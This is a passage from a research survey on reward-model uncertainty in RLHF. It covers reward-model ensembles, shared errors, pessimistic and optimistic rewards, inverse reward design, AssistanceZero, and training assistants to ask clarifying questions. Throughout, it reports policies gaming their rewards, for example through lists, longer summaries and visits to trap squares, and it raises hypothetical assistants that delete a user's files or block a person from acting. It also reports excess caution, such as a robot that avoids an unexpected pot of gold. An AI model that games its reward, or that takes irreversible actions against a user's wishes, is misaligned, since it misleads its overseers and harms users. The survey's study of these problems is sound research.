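The three barely differed when the penalty was strong. When it was weak, the single model and the ensemble from one run lost most or all of their benefit. The ensemble from different runs declined much less, but on the summarisation task the version made of small models still fell well below its best result.

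The judge could share the reward models' errors because it was trained on the same comparisons. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on them. PaLM 2 also preferred policies trained with ensembles, but its judgements showed more overoptimisation than the first judge's.

Some errors persisted in every ensemble. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data were lists, and lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. After training, lists made up roughly half of the answers from three of the five individual policies and from the policy trained on the whole ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original. Policies trained to write factually accurate news summaries learned to write short ones with few numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error.

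An ensemble can miss such errors because its members extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose raters slightly prefer longer summaries, and five models learn to add between 0.9 and 1.1 points for each extra sentence. For a summary with ten extra sentences, they add between 9 and 11 points. The standard deviation is only about 0.8, so the ensemble looks confident, even though no rater judged a summary that long. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that dropout may fail in the same way, since it does not directly measure how far an answer lies from the training data.

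### Errors that every model shares

Agreement between reward models is weak evidence that they are right if they share training data, raters and architecture. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why by splitting each model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part e of its own. If these parts are independent, then for J models

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(e)/J

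expected variance between the models' scores = Var(e) · (J − 1)/J.

The shared error, c, does not appear in the second line. Suppose c has a standard deviation of 1 and e, the error specific to each model, has one of 0.5. The standard deviation across five models will typically be about 0.5, while their average is off by about 1.02. With 100 models, the average is still off by about 1.00.

They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the shared error. If answers with bulleted lists were really one point worse than anyone thought, and every model overrated them by one point more, the scores would not change. Finding the error therefore requires outside evidence of quality.

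In tests on real models, a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. This corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors, and with that much correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The panel's true equivalent may be somewhat higher than 1.5, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and random noise in that judge looks like an error the whole panel shares.

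Ensembles can still help. On school mathematics problems, choosing answers by the average of five models' scores gave a correct answer 10% of the time, about 3 percentage points more than using single models. But a correct answer was available to choose for about 37% of the problems.

Using models from different developers may reduce the overlap in their errors without removing it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when they were more accurate. So better models may make fewer mistakes but have a larger fraction of them in common.

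Preference data can create the same kind of overlap. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' scores correlate with how typical an answer is of certain model families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Many of the answers in widely used preference datasets came from these families, so the reward models may have learned to favour a familiar style.

The outside evidence that would expose a shared error is hard to get. Afrin and Shihab derived a statistical guarantee for the mathematics problems, where answers can be checked. With 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs. For open-ended requests, it is unclear what to check against. They compared two judges from different model families as possible standards, and the judges' rankings were negatively correlated (−0.21).

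Raters can also make the same error. If they all judged the shared folder task by its cheerful closing message, the reward models trained on their choices would agree, and u would be small.

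## Lowering the reward where the model is unsure

Once a developer has estimated how far off each score may be, the simplest way to use the estimate is to subtract it from the score. Researchers call this pessimism. The policy is then trained on the lowered scores, so it gains less from answers that the reward model can't judge reliably.

In the discussion of selection, answer A scores 2.0 with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and answer B scores 2.5 with an error of standard deviation 2. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score gives 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so A now scores higher. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses a similar case, two actions with nearly equal scores but very different uncertainty, to illustrate the caution that RLHF and DPO lack.

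Bayes' rule gave almost the same values, 1.6 and 0.5. The two corrections differ when scores are low, because Bayes' rule raises a low score towards the average, while pessimism lowers every uncertain score. If an answer scores −3 with an error of standard deviation 2, its expected value is −0.6, but its pessimistic score is −5. This difference matters little when choosing the best of many answers, since the contenders all have high scores. An agent that cared only about average reward, and trusted its prior, would use the expected value. Pessimism suits a developer who has no good prior, or who considers a bad surprise worse than a missed improvement.

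### Three rules for an ensemble

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in language models. It compared three ways of combining the reward models' scores. The table applies each to the two sets of five scores used earlier, both of which average 2.

| Rule | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | −1, 0, 2, 4, 5 |
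|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Minimum | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Mean minus λ times the variance (λ = 0.5) | 1.99 | −0.6 |

Using the mean score is not cautious, because one model that scores an answer far too high still pulls the average up. Using the minimum protects the policy as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. The minimum has no setting to tune, but it can hold the policy back when a single model scores an answer too low. The variance rule lets the developer choose how much disagreement between the models lowers the reward.

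Coste and colleagues copied Gao and colleagues' experimental design, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment. Their ensembles contained five smaller models, which shared their pretraining and differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In half of the set-ups, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

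In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final result over a single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped labels. The minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean rule did when labels were flipped.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which reduced quality considerably. With flipped labels, the variance of the reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training under the mean rule but only about 20% under the variance rule, so the variance rule's penalty kept the policy away from answers on which the models disagreed.

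These models are small and old, and the advantage over plain averaging isn't universal, as the results of Eisenstein and colleagues showed.

### One formula behind the rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a theoretical paper from June 2026, derives all three rules from one expression. It starts by treating the reward of an answer as a distribution p over possible values, which an ensemble or a Bayesian head can supply. An imaginary adversary may then replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays for moving away from p:

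pessimistic reward = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

With a large β, the adversary can barely move. With a small one, it can put nearly all the probability on the worst value. The adversary's best choice is

Q(r) ∝ p(r) · exp(−r/β),

which is the policy formula for RLHF with the sign reversed, so that low rewards gain probability. Substituting this Q back in cancels the terms in E_Q[r] and leaves

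pessimistic reward = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over p.

As β grows, this expression approaches the mean. As β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the lowest possible value, which for an ensemble is the minimum score. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals exactly

μ − σ²/(2β),

which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, this is an approximation that leaves out skew and everything beyond it.

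Suppose ten reward models score an answer. Eight give it 2 and two give it −3, so the mean is 1 and the sample variance is about 4.4.

| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | −2.2 | −3.4 |
| 0.1 | −2.8 | −21.2 |

At β = 5, the adversary raises the probability of −3 from 20% to about 40%, and the approximation is close. At β = 0.5, the adversary raises that probability to more than 99.9%. The approximation is then below the lowest score from any of the ten models, so no weighted average of their scores could be that low, and at β = 0.1 it is far lower still.

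The paper nevertheless recommends the approximation for small ensembles, because skew is even harder to estimate than variance from a handful of scores. With five models and normally distributed scores, the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. The exact formula is also weak with few models, because it can't account for a low score that none of them gave.

Developers still have to choose how cautious to be, even though the formula sets λ from the KL penalty. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 in their earlier experiments, which would make λ 50, but they set λ to 0.1 in one of their reinforcement learning comparisons. The paper allows the adversary's β to differ from the policy's, but it would have to be 500 times as large to give a λ of 0.1.

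The formula treats spread in the scores the same way whatever its source. If the ten scores came from ten people instead of ten models, the same calculation at β = 0.5 would let the two who disliked the answer almost determine the result. Giving them that much influence may be right when the answer is dangerous but wrong when it is a joke. A developer who lowers the reward when people disagree is choosing a voting rule, even if unintentionally.

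### When doubt raises the reward

The same paper shows that an equally natural derivation leads to the opposite result. A common way to interpret the RLHF objective is to imagine an event, "this answer is optimal", whose probability is exp(r/β) once the scores have been shifted so that none exceeds zero. If the reward is uncertain, the laws of probability say to average that probability over the possible rewards. Combining it with the starting model by Bayes' rule gives a policy proportional to π₀ · E[exp(r/β)], which is what ordinary training would produce from the reward

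optimistic reward = β · log E[exp(r/β)].

This is never below the mean, and for a normal distribution it equals μ + σ²/(2β). The exponential grows so quickly that the highest scores dominate the average. In the ten-model example, the optimistic reward is 1.3 at β = 5 and 1.9 at β = 0.5.

If the starting model is equally likely to give that answer and one that every reward model scores at exactly 1, the choice of reward determines which it favors after training. At β = 0.5, training on the mean leaves the two equally likely, training on the optimistic reward makes the disputed answer about six times as likely as the other, and training on the pessimistic reward makes it about 600 times less likely. All three policies use the same ten scores, so representing doubt does not by itself make a system cautious, and someone has to decide how the doubt should affect the reward.

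Reinforcement learning researchers often reward an agent for trying unfamiliar actions, because this optimism lets it learn how they turn out. A policy trained against a fixed reward model can't learn this way. If the reward model overrates an answer, the policy receives the same inflated score every time it gives that answer, and nobody corrects the score.

### A written reward as evidence

The uncertainty discussed so far arises because people's choices only partly determine the reward model. A reward that an engineer writes by hand can also be wrong, but it comes with no estimate of its uncertainty. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed treating a handwritten reward as evidence of what the engineer intended, given the situations the engineer had in mind.

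In their example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She considers only places with dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, so if it follows the reward as written, it drives straight through.

The method assumes that Alice probably wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour in the places she pictured. Write w for the true weights on each type of terrain, and φ for how often a robot following Alice's reward would cross each type there. Then

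P(written reward | w) = exp(c · w·φ) / Z(w).

Here w·φ is how good that behaviour is if w is correct, and c is Alice's competence as a designer. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written, to compare her choice with the alternatives. Multiplying by a prior over w gives the probability of each possible true reward.

None of the places Alice pictured contains lava, so the lava count in φ is zero whatever reward she writes. The true weight on lava is multiplied by that zero and drops out of the formula. The robot therefore learns a lot about dirt and grass from her reward, but it stays as unsure about lava as it was under its prior.

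Calculating Z(w) exactly is impractical because it requires working out how a robot would behave under every alternative reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sampled a limited number of alternatives or used a shortcut in which the robot infers Alice's reward as if she had demonstrated the behaviour φ several times.

A robot can represent its uncertainty about the reward and still cross the lava. Suppose travel time lowers the reward by 5 on a short route through one patch of lava and by 8 on a detour, and the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The short route is worth −5 on average, so a robot that maximises the average takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a set of plausible rewards and pick the route with the best worst case. The worst case is −15 for the short route and −8 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

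The experiments used grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In a more realistic version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square, and the designer had fitted the reward to samples of the familiar terrain. The cautious robot still avoided lava that the robot that took the reward literally entered. The task became much harder for every method when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label each square as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

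In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training but disagreed on lava. Alice's reward used one sensor, but a reward using the other would have worked just as well in training. The cautious robot went only to the target that both sensors recognised. The legal reasoning model that learned to produce citations and jargon had a similar problem. If those features accompanied sound reasoning in the cases its designers had in mind, their reward was as much evidence that they wanted sound reasoning as that they wanted citations and jargon.

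Worst-case planning has a technical problem that averaging avoids, which is that adding the same amount to every reward in one scenario can change its choice. In the shared folder example, deleting was worth 10 if the group wanted the files gone and −40 if it didn't, while archiving was worth 3 either way, so worst-case planning favours archiving. Adding 60 to both rewards for the group that wants its files raises deleting to 20 and archiving to 63. This doesn't change that group's preferences or the difference between the two actions' average rewards. But the worst case is now 10 for deleting and 3 for archiving, so the cautious assistant deletes.

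The worst case therefore means little until all the candidate rewards share a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several, such as giving the robot's starting position a value of zero under every candidate. Setting the behaviour expected in training to zero worked best in their maps, though they expect the right choice to vary. Ensembles have the same problem. If one reward model scores everything three points lower than the rest, it will supply the minimum for almost every answer, so the other models will rarely affect the result.

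### Results from 2026

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied pessimism to best-of-n selection. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers to school mathematics problems. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so they used its error as the measure of uncertainty and subtracted it from the reward model's score. The table gives accuracy at the best number of candidates and at 512 candidates.

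| Selection by | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 (harder maths) | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Score minus uncertainty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Lowest uncertainty, ignoring the score | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On school mathematics, the penalty removed most of the decline. But on the two harder tests, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best (bottom row). Using the reward model's score therefore made the results worse, even with the penalty.

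Part of the benefit may come from formatting. The instructions asked for the final number after a marker, and in the paper's main example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing that marker. The penalty moved it to 996th place. A subtle error in a well-formatted answer might be harder to detect than an unfamiliar layout. The choice of features also mattered a lot. When the small network predicted the output of a random network instead, accuracy at 512 candidates never rose above 75%.

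That experiment changed which answer a fixed model returned, whereas Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trained policies in toy worlds. The agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid with a goal worth 10 and three traps that gave a misleading reward on every visit. Training divided each action's estimated value by a number that grew with two kinds of uncertainty, disagreement among several value estimates and disagreement among simulated annotators.

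Over the last 100 episodes, a standard agent visited the traps 4,289.5 times on average and the cautious agent 274 times, a reduction of 94%. The average reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23. Singha explains that the low reward is intentional because the reward was in the traps. But reaching the goal gave a reward of 10, so an average of 1.23 suggests that the agent may often have avoided the traps without reaching the goal. The method also assumes that the reward is most wrong where uncertainty is highest, which a developer would need to establish.

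Dividing the reward, unlike subtracting from it, shrinks values towards zero, as Bayes' rule does, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better. If uncertainty makes the divisor 4, an action worth −4 rises to −1.

Pan and colleagues reduce how much an uncertain answer can influence GRPO training, without changing its score. They multiply the answer's effect on the policy by S/(S + N), where S estimates how much the answers in the group really differ in quality and N is the noise in that answer's score. In their example, the long answer with the unreliable score of 20 would lose nearly all its influence. However, their formula still compares each answer with the group's plain average, which that score has raised to 9. The useful answer scores 8, so training still lowers its probability. They report how well their method identifies reliable scores but no results from training a policy with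 it.

### What caution costs

Pessimism can only account for uncertainty that shows up in the estimate. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the models in an ensemble are right on average, a policy trained on their combined score approaches the best achievable result as the ensemble grows. The shortfall shrinks at a rate of one over the square root of the ensemble's size. If the models share a bias, the policy still converges, but on behaviour that scores well under the biased reward.

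Penalising disagreement can make a shared error more attractive. Suppose the models all overrate a worthless answer, by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.2. A better answer is truly worth 3.5, and the models get it right on average but with a standard deviation of 1. The mean scores favour the better answer, 3.5 to 3. With β = 0.1, the formula for a normal distribution subtracts 0.2 from the worthless answer's score and 5 from the better one's, so the worthless answer ends up ahead, 2.8 to −1.5.

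Developers need new evidence to find such errors, and where they look for it matters. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI judge that is accurate on ordinary answers but overrates a few rare ones. Experts can label only a limited number of answers before training begins. If those answers come from the starting model, they will seldom include the rare ones, so the judge will look reliable until training makes the overrated answers more common. The paper's method instead samples answers from a model already optimised against the judge, and gives extra weight to that model's less likely answers.

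Dandapanthula and colleagues prove how many fewer labels their method can need than ordinary sampling in a simple case where each label corrects the judge on only one answer. Suppose 100 bad answers together make up 0.1% of what the starting model writes. By their formulas, about 71,000 labels on ordinary samples would still be likely to miss around a dozen of them, while about 1,500 labels chosen by their method would cover all 100 with 95% probability. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with samples chosen by their method reduced reward hacking, which persisted when the judge was corrected with ordinary samples. The method does not look for disagreement between models, so it could in principle find an error that every model shares. But it assumes that the judge is never too far from the truth, which they acknowledge developers usually can't verify.

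Another drawback is that a pessimistic reward favors answers like the starting model's, because these usually have the lowest uncertainty. Yu and colleagues built in this bias by training their small network on the starting model's answers. The reward then discourages new kinds of answers, good or bad, and, like the KL penalty, offers little protection against flaws the starting model already has.

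Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that staying close to the starting model can increase reward hacking later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, then trained each version further against an ensemble of reward models. Their measure of reward hacking rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. This is weak evidence, because three values would fall in that order by chance one time in six. β also set the strength of the penalty in the second stage, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect in the first. They argue that a high β makes answers less varied before the second stage, but they measured almost equal variety in the three versions.

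The most direct drawback is excess caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot that avoids lava because its designer never mentioned it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason. They expect that the robot could make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions.

A pessimistic reward won't necessarily encourage the assistant to ask clarifying questions. Suppose asking about the shared folder scores 3.0 and archiving the files scores 2.5, but few of the training comparisons included a clarifying question, so the standard deviation is 1.0 for asking and 0.2 for archiving. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 2.0 for asking and 2.3 for archiving, so the assistant archives the files without asking.

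## Training assistants to ask

Lowering uncertain scores can discourage an assistant from asking questions, because the score doesn't reflect what happens after a question. Developers can change this by scoring the whole interaction, hiding the person's goal from the assistant, and deducting points for each question.

Suppose developers train an assistant on many versions of the shared folder task, and the group wants the old files deleted in 90% of them. The assistant doesn't know which version it has, but it can ask a simulated user who does. At the end, it receives the reward for what happened to the files, minus 1 if it asked. Deleting at once earns 5 on average, and asking first earns 8.3. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns more on average, so the assistant should learn to ask, even though each run ends in a single reward number.

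The three changes depend on each other. If raters score only the first reply, they miss the benefit of the question. An assistant that can see the goal earns 9.3 without asking anything. And if questions carry no penalty, training doesn't discourage pointless ones, such as asking the group to confirm what it just said.

Some designs limit the number of questions instead of penalizing each one. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), the assistant is given only part of the information about a task. It can send up to five questions to a second model that has all the information, and must then produce its final output.

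### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to a much larger problem. In its assistance game, an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and the hidden goal is the finished house. The game has more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier experiments with assistance games.

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each empty or holding one of nine types of block. The person sees a blueprint of the house, but the assistant sees only the grid and what the person does. Both can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. They gain 1 point for each action that brings the grid closer to the blueprint and lose 1 point for each that takes it further away. The assistant cannot ask questions in words.

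The researchers first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant easily learned to build a house from a blueprint it could see, but when the blueprint was hidden, it learned to do almost nothing. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so a block with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, and the assistant should place it only if p is above 50%. Early in training, the assistant can't predict the house and most of its blocks are wrong, so doing nothing earns more. The shared reward also depends on the person's actions, which makes it hard to tell whether the assistant helped.

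Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and adding a training signal for correct blocks raised the share of the house it built to just 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it might gain by doing the work itself and stopping the person from acting.

They concluded that PPO struggles because it must learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time. AssistanceZero separates these two jobs. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The AssistanceZero network has four outputs:

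- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the total future reward
- a prediction of the blueprint, as probabilities for the block in each cell
- a prediction of the person's next action

Before acting, the assistant searches through many imagined futures. At each step of the search, it chooses an action for itself, samples one for the person from the network's prediction, and works out the resulting grid. It can't look up the reward because it doesn't know the blueprint, so it averages over the possible blueprints θ:

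estimated reward = Σ p(θ | h′) · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

Here s is the current grid, a_H and a_R are the person's and the assistant's actions, and h′ is the history including those imagined actions. If the person places glass somewhere in an imagined future, the predicted blueprint becomes more likely to have glass there. The search therefore treats the person's actions as evidence of what they want. In the folder example, the same connection between what the person does and what they want made asking worth 8.3 instead of 3.8.

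Training then adjusts the network's action probabilities towards the actions the search preferred, and its reward estimates towards the rewards that followed. It also corrects the network's predictions of the blueprint and the person's actions by comparing them with the true blueprint and what the person did. The network can therefore learn about houses even from games in which the assistant placed no blocks.

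The table shows results with a simulated person on houses that the assistant had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning off the search after training did not change the number of actions or the share built, so the search was useful mainly for training the network.

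### Simulated and real people

An assistant that trains with a simulated person may learn habits that don't suit real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulations. The two that simply maximised reward built about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people built 25%. Simulations that imitated recordings of five people predicted individual actions well, but built only about 9% in that time. The researchers chose one that combined imitation with planning, which built 26%. An assistant that trained with this simulation reduced the number of actions the simulated person took from 245 to 179.

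They then tested that assistant with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then four times in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated an expert helper, and with a human expert. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

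The imitating assistant was a fairly weak baseline, because the researchers recorded only nine games with an expert helper. They also didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, since raters would struggle to judge a single action such as a step to the left. The study therefore shows that assistance games can work on a large problem, but not that they work better than RLHF.

The assistant learned what people wanted by watching them and from their corrections. When a participant outlined a foundation, it dug out the rest. When it built the walls too high and the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. This works well when mistakes are easy to undo, but an assistant that learned about the shared folder this way might have to delete some drafts before anyone corrected it.

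### From building to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed extending the method to language models, but didn't test this. Messages would replace the building actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

A few months later, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) noted that researchers had still not applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. It extended the theory to goals that change during a conversation. The assistant keeps a list of possible goals in ordinary language, with a probability for each, so people can read its estimates of what they want.

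In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) followed much of the proposed recipe. They trained small assistants in conversations of up to five exchanges with simulated users. The judges saw the user's goal and scored the whole conversation, while the assistant saw only the messages. The researchers varied the simulated user, including a language model instructed to play a user and another trained on messages from real chatbot users.

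In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model did no better than the original assistant, winning 51% of comparisons. The one trained with the more realistic simulator won 58%.

This difference didn't show in the training scores. The first assistant's score with the role-playing model it trained with rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. It scored only 72.9 with the realistic simulator, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. Suh and colleagues explain that role-playing models are too cooperative and predictable, while real users rephrase things confusingly and leave out steps. Using a larger role-playing model didn't significantly help.

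These results support training on whole conversations, provided the simulated user is realistic. They don't show that the better assistant asked better questions, because the judges scored the overall quality of its replies.

### Rewarding information

Other researchers have trained models specifically to ask questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a small model, the clarifier, to agents that handle customer requests. After the agent uses a tool, the clarifier uses the result to decide whether to ask the user a question.

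Its reward measures how much the answer helps it predict the user's true goal G, which the researchers know during training:

reward = [log P(G | history, question, answer) − log P(G | history)] / L,

where L is the length of the written goal in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. If an answer raises the probability of a ten-token goal from 1% to 8%, the reward is ln(8)/10, or about 0.21. Staying silent earns zero. A pointless question can earn less than zero, because the extra text may make the goal harder to predict.

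The simulated user gives information only in response to specific, relevant questions. Otherwise, the clarifier could earn a high reward by asking "Can you tell me more?" every time.

Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on retail tasks, then tested it with five different agents on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, while the clarifier asked 1.2 questions and added only 0.3 steps per task. A larger clarifier without this training asked more than twice as many questions and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, where it amounted to fewer than three extra successes per agent.

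The clarifier's effect on success depended on how its questions were rewarded. In a separate comparison with one agent, success averaged 15.4% without a clarifier and 17.8% with the trained one. When another language model instead rewarded questions for how good they seemed, success fell to 13.2%.

But information gain doesn't depend on the stakes. In the folder example, asking whether to delete the files yields an average gain of 0.33, before dividing by length. Asking which of two equally likely names to give the archive yields 0.69. A system that maximised information would ask about the name, even if nobody cared about it and deleting the drafts would be a disaster.

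### Comparing a question with acting

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and uses the value of information instead. Its method, REVOIR, needs no additional training. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then proposes questions, simulates the user's answers, and estimates how good its best action would be after each answer. It asks only if this estimate, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than its estimate for acting now.

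REVOIR can also allow for corrections. Suppose the assistant moves the old files to a recycle bin, and restoring and archiving them after a complaint reduces the value of the outcome by 2. Deleting first is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 9.1, more than the 8.3 for asking, because a correction is needed only when the guess is wrong, whereas asking interrupts the group every time.

In one test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR was the only method that reduced the total number of clarifying questions and corrections when users could correct its answers.

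Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for the users in those examples and 56% for new users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

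The method looks only one question ahead, so it may skip a question that helps only when combined with another. The experiments used only simulated users.

### Two kinds of doubt

An agent that is only 40% confident in its next step may have an unclear request or just a difficult task. Asking the user helps if the request is unclear, but probably not if the task is just difficult. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has the agent report two numbers. Before choosing an action, the agent rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (missing critical details). It then chooses an action and rates its confidence in that action. If the incompleteness rating is at least 0.5, the agent must ask the user. Like REVOIR, this method requires no additional training.

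Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which had details removed. The main measure, F1, combines the share of the agent's questions that were necessary with the share of unclear tasks on which it asked. On household tasks, the average F1 was 0.68, 73% higher than with a single confidence score.

That improvement is less impressive when compared with an agent that always asks, which has an F1 of 0.67 when half the tasks are unclear. The new method averaged only 0.46 on shopping tasks. However, F1 favors constant asking. The method correctly decided whether to ask on 68% of household tasks, compared with 50% for always asking, but on only 49% of shopping tasks.

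Average task success across all the benchmarks, including ordinary ones, was 27.0% with two numbers and 28.6% with one. Matsnev suggests that assessing the request takes effort away from the task, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

### Questions people can answer

Asking for important missing information doesn't help if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this in software repair. Someone who reports a bug can usually share an error message, but may not know the order in which the program's internal components run.

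The researchers removed details from bug reports and measured which omissions went with failure. Error information appeared to matter most, although the ranking was uncertain. They then trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, to ask all its questions before a separate agent began the repair. Its reward gave equal weight to four qualities:

- The report doesn't already contain the answer.
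- The questions differ from each other and suit the particular bug.
- The original, complete report contains the answer, which suggests that the user could supply it.
- The answer is a kind of information that tends to help.

A set of questions that failed an early check received no credit for later checks. This kept the model from earning credit for "answerable" questions whose answers it had already been given.

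| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the helpfulness reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| None, with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

Of the 250 bugs, CLARITI fixed only three more than GPT-5, so its main advantage was asking fewer questions. Removing the details had lowered the success rate, and CLARITI recovered three-quarters of that loss.

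Vijayvargiya and colleagues' own measurements cast doubt on their conclusion from the fifth row that unanswerable questions do active harm. Removing the answerability reward reduced the share of answerable questions only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small a change to explain such a large drop. Before reinforcement learning, the model's share was 38%, but it fixed only 24.2% of the bugs. Which answerable questions a model asks probably matters as well.

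### Written rules about asking

Developers also describe in writing how they want their models to handle doubt. OpenAI does this in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example much like the shared folder, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To prevent such mistakes, OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate.

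This resembles the value of information because it focuses on doubts that could change an action. But the passage gives no guidance on how to weigh an interruption against a mistake. When OpenAI announced an earlier revision, it also said that users and developers can override most of the guidelines.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith, et al., 2026) relies more on judgment. It generally favors cultivating good values over imposing strict rules, and it defines helpfulness as care for people's deeper interests and intentions rather than naive instruction-following.

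The constitution also covers uncertainty about morality itself. It says Claude should treat collective moral knowledge as still evolving and try to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". In *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, the commentator rickmossart quotes this passage and wishes for firmer guidance. Calibration is hard to check here because there is no agreed list of correct moral answers to compare with the stated probabilities.

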